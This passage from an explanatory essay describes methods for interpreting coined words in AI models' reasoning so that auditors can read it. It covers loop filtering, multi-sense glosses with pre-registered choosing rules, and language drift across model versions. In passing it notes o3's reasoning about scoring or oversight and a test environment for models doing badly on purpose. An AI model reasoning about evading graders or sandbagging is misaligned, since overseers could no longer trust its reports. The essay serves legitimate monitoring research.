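A team should therefore separate loops from single uses before it tests a gloss. It should identify loops by form, for example as "any string of three or more words that recurs within the next hundred words", because a rule based on meaning would let it discard inconvenient cases. Pooling loops with single uses can distort the results. For example, if a word changes behaviour by 30 points in single uses but has no effect in loops, and 40% of its occurrences are in loops, the average effect is 18 points.

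### Four remedies

When a single gloss fails, the team can do one of four things:

| Remedy | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Broaden the gloss | The word is general | Predictions become less specific |
| List several senses, with a rule for choosing | The word is ambiguous | Each sense and the rule need new tests |
| Tie the gloss to one model version | The meaning changed during training | The team has to repeat the test for each version |
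| Report no stable meaning | No gloss survives on fresh contexts | An auditor gets no reading of the word |

For "watchers", the team could broaden the gloss to "anyone who can see my output and act on it". This covers graders and the other players, but also the user. An auditor who reads "watchers might object" could then no longer tell whether the model was worried about a hidden test or a rival bidder. Broadening a gloss is right only if the word has one general meaning rather than several separate ones.

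A list of senses keeps the detail, but it also makes it too easy to defend a bad gloss by adding another sense. Philosopher Saul Kripke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called it "the lazy man's approach" to claim an ambiguity whenever a theory runs into trouble. Paul Grice similarly advised against assuming more senses than necessary. Kripke suggested checking whether other languages have separate words for the supposed senses. Similarly, a team could check whether other models write "graders" in one kind of context and "onlookers" in the other. Finding separate words would be only weak evidence of separate senses, because Croatian has different words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, and that doesn't make "uncle" ambiguous in English.

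A team can easily conclude too soon that a word has "no stable meaning", because it may not have thought of the right gloss. The team should report which glosses failed and whether deleting the word changed the model's behaviour. If deletion changed nothing, the word may be padding in those contexts. A large change means the word has a function that nobody has yet described, and an auditor should be told about it.

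### Why the choosing rule needs fresh contexts

Adding a sense to a list makes the list fit the old contexts better, even if the sense is wrong. Suppose again that a wrong gloss has a 70% chance of reading acceptably in any one passage. If a researcher can choose the better of two wrong glosses for each passage, the chance rises to 1 − 0.3², or 91%, and with three it is about 97%. The chance of fitting all five passages in a sample rises from 17% with one gloss to 62% with two and 87% with three. A list of 400 senses, one for each held-out context, would fit all of those contexts perfectly but would be useless for interpreting the word in the next transcript.

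A rule for choosing between the senses removes this freedom, but only if the team writes it down before the test and the rule doesn't depend on any text after the coined word. For "watchers", the rule might be: "If the passage mentions players outside the deal who can see the offers, the word means those players. Otherwise it means whatever grades or monitors my output from outside the task." Two people should apply the rule separately to some of the contexts. If they often choose different senses, the rule isn't clear enough.

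The team can't test this rule on its 400 held-out contexts, because it has now used them to find the new sense. A simpler rule, that the word means players in bargaining games and graders everywhere else, would fit those contexts almost as well. Fresh contexts can separate the two rules if the team chooses them carefully:

| Fresh task | Rule about visible offers | Rule about bargaining games |
|---|---|---|
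| Bargaining with open offers | Players | Players |
| Bargaining with sealed offers | Graders | Players |
| Auction with open bids | Players | Graders |

Another set of 100 ordinary bargaining contexts could confirm that the second sense exists, but it would say little about which rule is right.

The rule also has to do better than the original gloss by itself. Suppose readers use four methods to predict the model's behaviour in 200 fresh contexts, with these invented results:

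| Method of choosing the sense | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 63% |
| Always the grader sense | 66% |
| The rule written in advance | 76% |
| Whichever sense turns out to fit better | 89% |

The rule is 10 points better than always using the grader sense, which would justify a second sense. An auditor could never achieve the higher figure of 89%, because it requires knowing what the model did next. A team that assigned senses after reading the whole transcript would report a figure close to 89%.

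A longer list of senses also requires more contexts for testing. If each sense has to pass its own equivalence test with about 400 contexts, two senses need about 800 fresh contexts and five need about 2,000. For a rare word, the team may run out of transcripts before it has tested every sense.

### Carrying a gloss to another model

Even a gloss that has passed every test may fail on the next version of the model. Sullivan and Koller approach this problem with both a theory and their experiment on small models. They define language drift as the average divergence between how people would respond to a prompt and how the model responds, counting both its reasoning and its answer:

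LD(model) = average over prompts of D(human response ‖ model response)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the work on translating messages between agents. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on correct answers alone puts no limit on this drift, because the reward doesn't depend on the wording of the reasoning. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does limit the drift. These results show what each kind of training permits, and Sullivan and Koller stress that they don't show how much drift will occur in practice.

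Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. By their definition, a model that always gives the right answer has infinite drift, even if it reasons in perfect English, because people sometimes give wrong answers. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that better reasoning requires stranger language. They reply that when a model writes the usual human reasoning on a problem people usually get wrong, and then gives the right answer, it must be interpreting that reasoning differently. That is possible, but the model could also have reasoned correctly in ordinary English.

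Their experiment is more useful for judging whether a gloss will carry over. Across its 30 training runs, three outside models and the sister runs tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning. The legibility figures below compare runs trained on rewards with runs trained to imitate worked solutions. Each figure summarises the difference across ten cut-off points, and a negative figure means readers followed the rewarded runs' reasoning less well.

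| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after training on rewards | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after imitating solutions | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to sister runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

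The rows at similar accuracy compare checkpoints that solved about the same share of problems, so the gap for Llama and Gemma isn't just a result of the rewarded runs being worse at maths. Sullivan and Koller conclude that models drift when they have to learn something new. Their view that each run drifts in its own direction is less well supported. For both models, the gap was smaller when the readers were sister runs than when they were outside models, which suggests that sister runs share some of the drift. This comparison is rough, though, because the two groups of readers had different prompts.

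Some of the example transcripts seem to show small changes of meaning. In a problem about a dog's grooming bill, a rewarded Llama run writes that "the total cost of the dog is $100", when $100 is the price of the grooming. In another, it has to find 2 fewer than 25, and writes "2 - 25 = 23". With the usual meaning of the minus sign, the answer would be −23. If the model regularly writes subtractions in this order, the sign has a new use that a gloss could describe. One published example isn't enough to tell whether this is a regular use or an occasional slip by a very small model.

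It is safest to treat a gloss as established only for the checkpoint on which the team tested it. When a new version comes out, the team tests the unchanged gloss on new transcripts from the same tasks. The mix of tasks must also stay the same, because training can change how often a topic comes up. According to OpenAI, between a late checkpoint and its release, the share of o3's transcripts with reasoning about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log-keeping environment, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the environment that tests whether the model does badly on purpose. A word with a different sense in each environment could seem to change meaning just because its uses had moved from one environment to the other.

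Some researchers think this worry applies to very few words. One of them read hundreds of chains of thought from open-weight models and concluded that most of the odd text was human shorthand. On logic puzzles about animals, DeepSeek V3.2 dropped verbs and spaces as its reasoning went on, and shortened "Dog" to "Dg". "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a sample passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out, which is evidence against a private code designed to save space. In another transcript, a Chinese phrase had a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a typical mistake for someone typing on a phonetic keyboard. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text.

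If most odd words come from human notes, their glosses should work well for other models, which have learned from similar text. "Dg" probably means "dog" in any of them. This argument is much less convincing for o3's "marinade", which doesn't resemble anyone's shorthand. Another researcher compares o3's reasoning before its safety training to private notes on a phone, whose abbreviations have changed over the years until only the writer can read them. On this view, a word can start as ordinary English and end up with a meaning that other models don't share.

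Even when related models share a word, a gloss that fits one model's use of it may not fit another's. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both write some of o3's odd words, perhaps because they share a base model with o3 or because OpenAI trained them on o3's reasoning. Either would make a gloss written for o3 more likely to fit these models than a model from another company. But a later model could copy a word from o3's transcripts without learning to use it the same way, so a team that wants to reuse o3's gloss for "marinade" still has to test it on the later model's transcripts.
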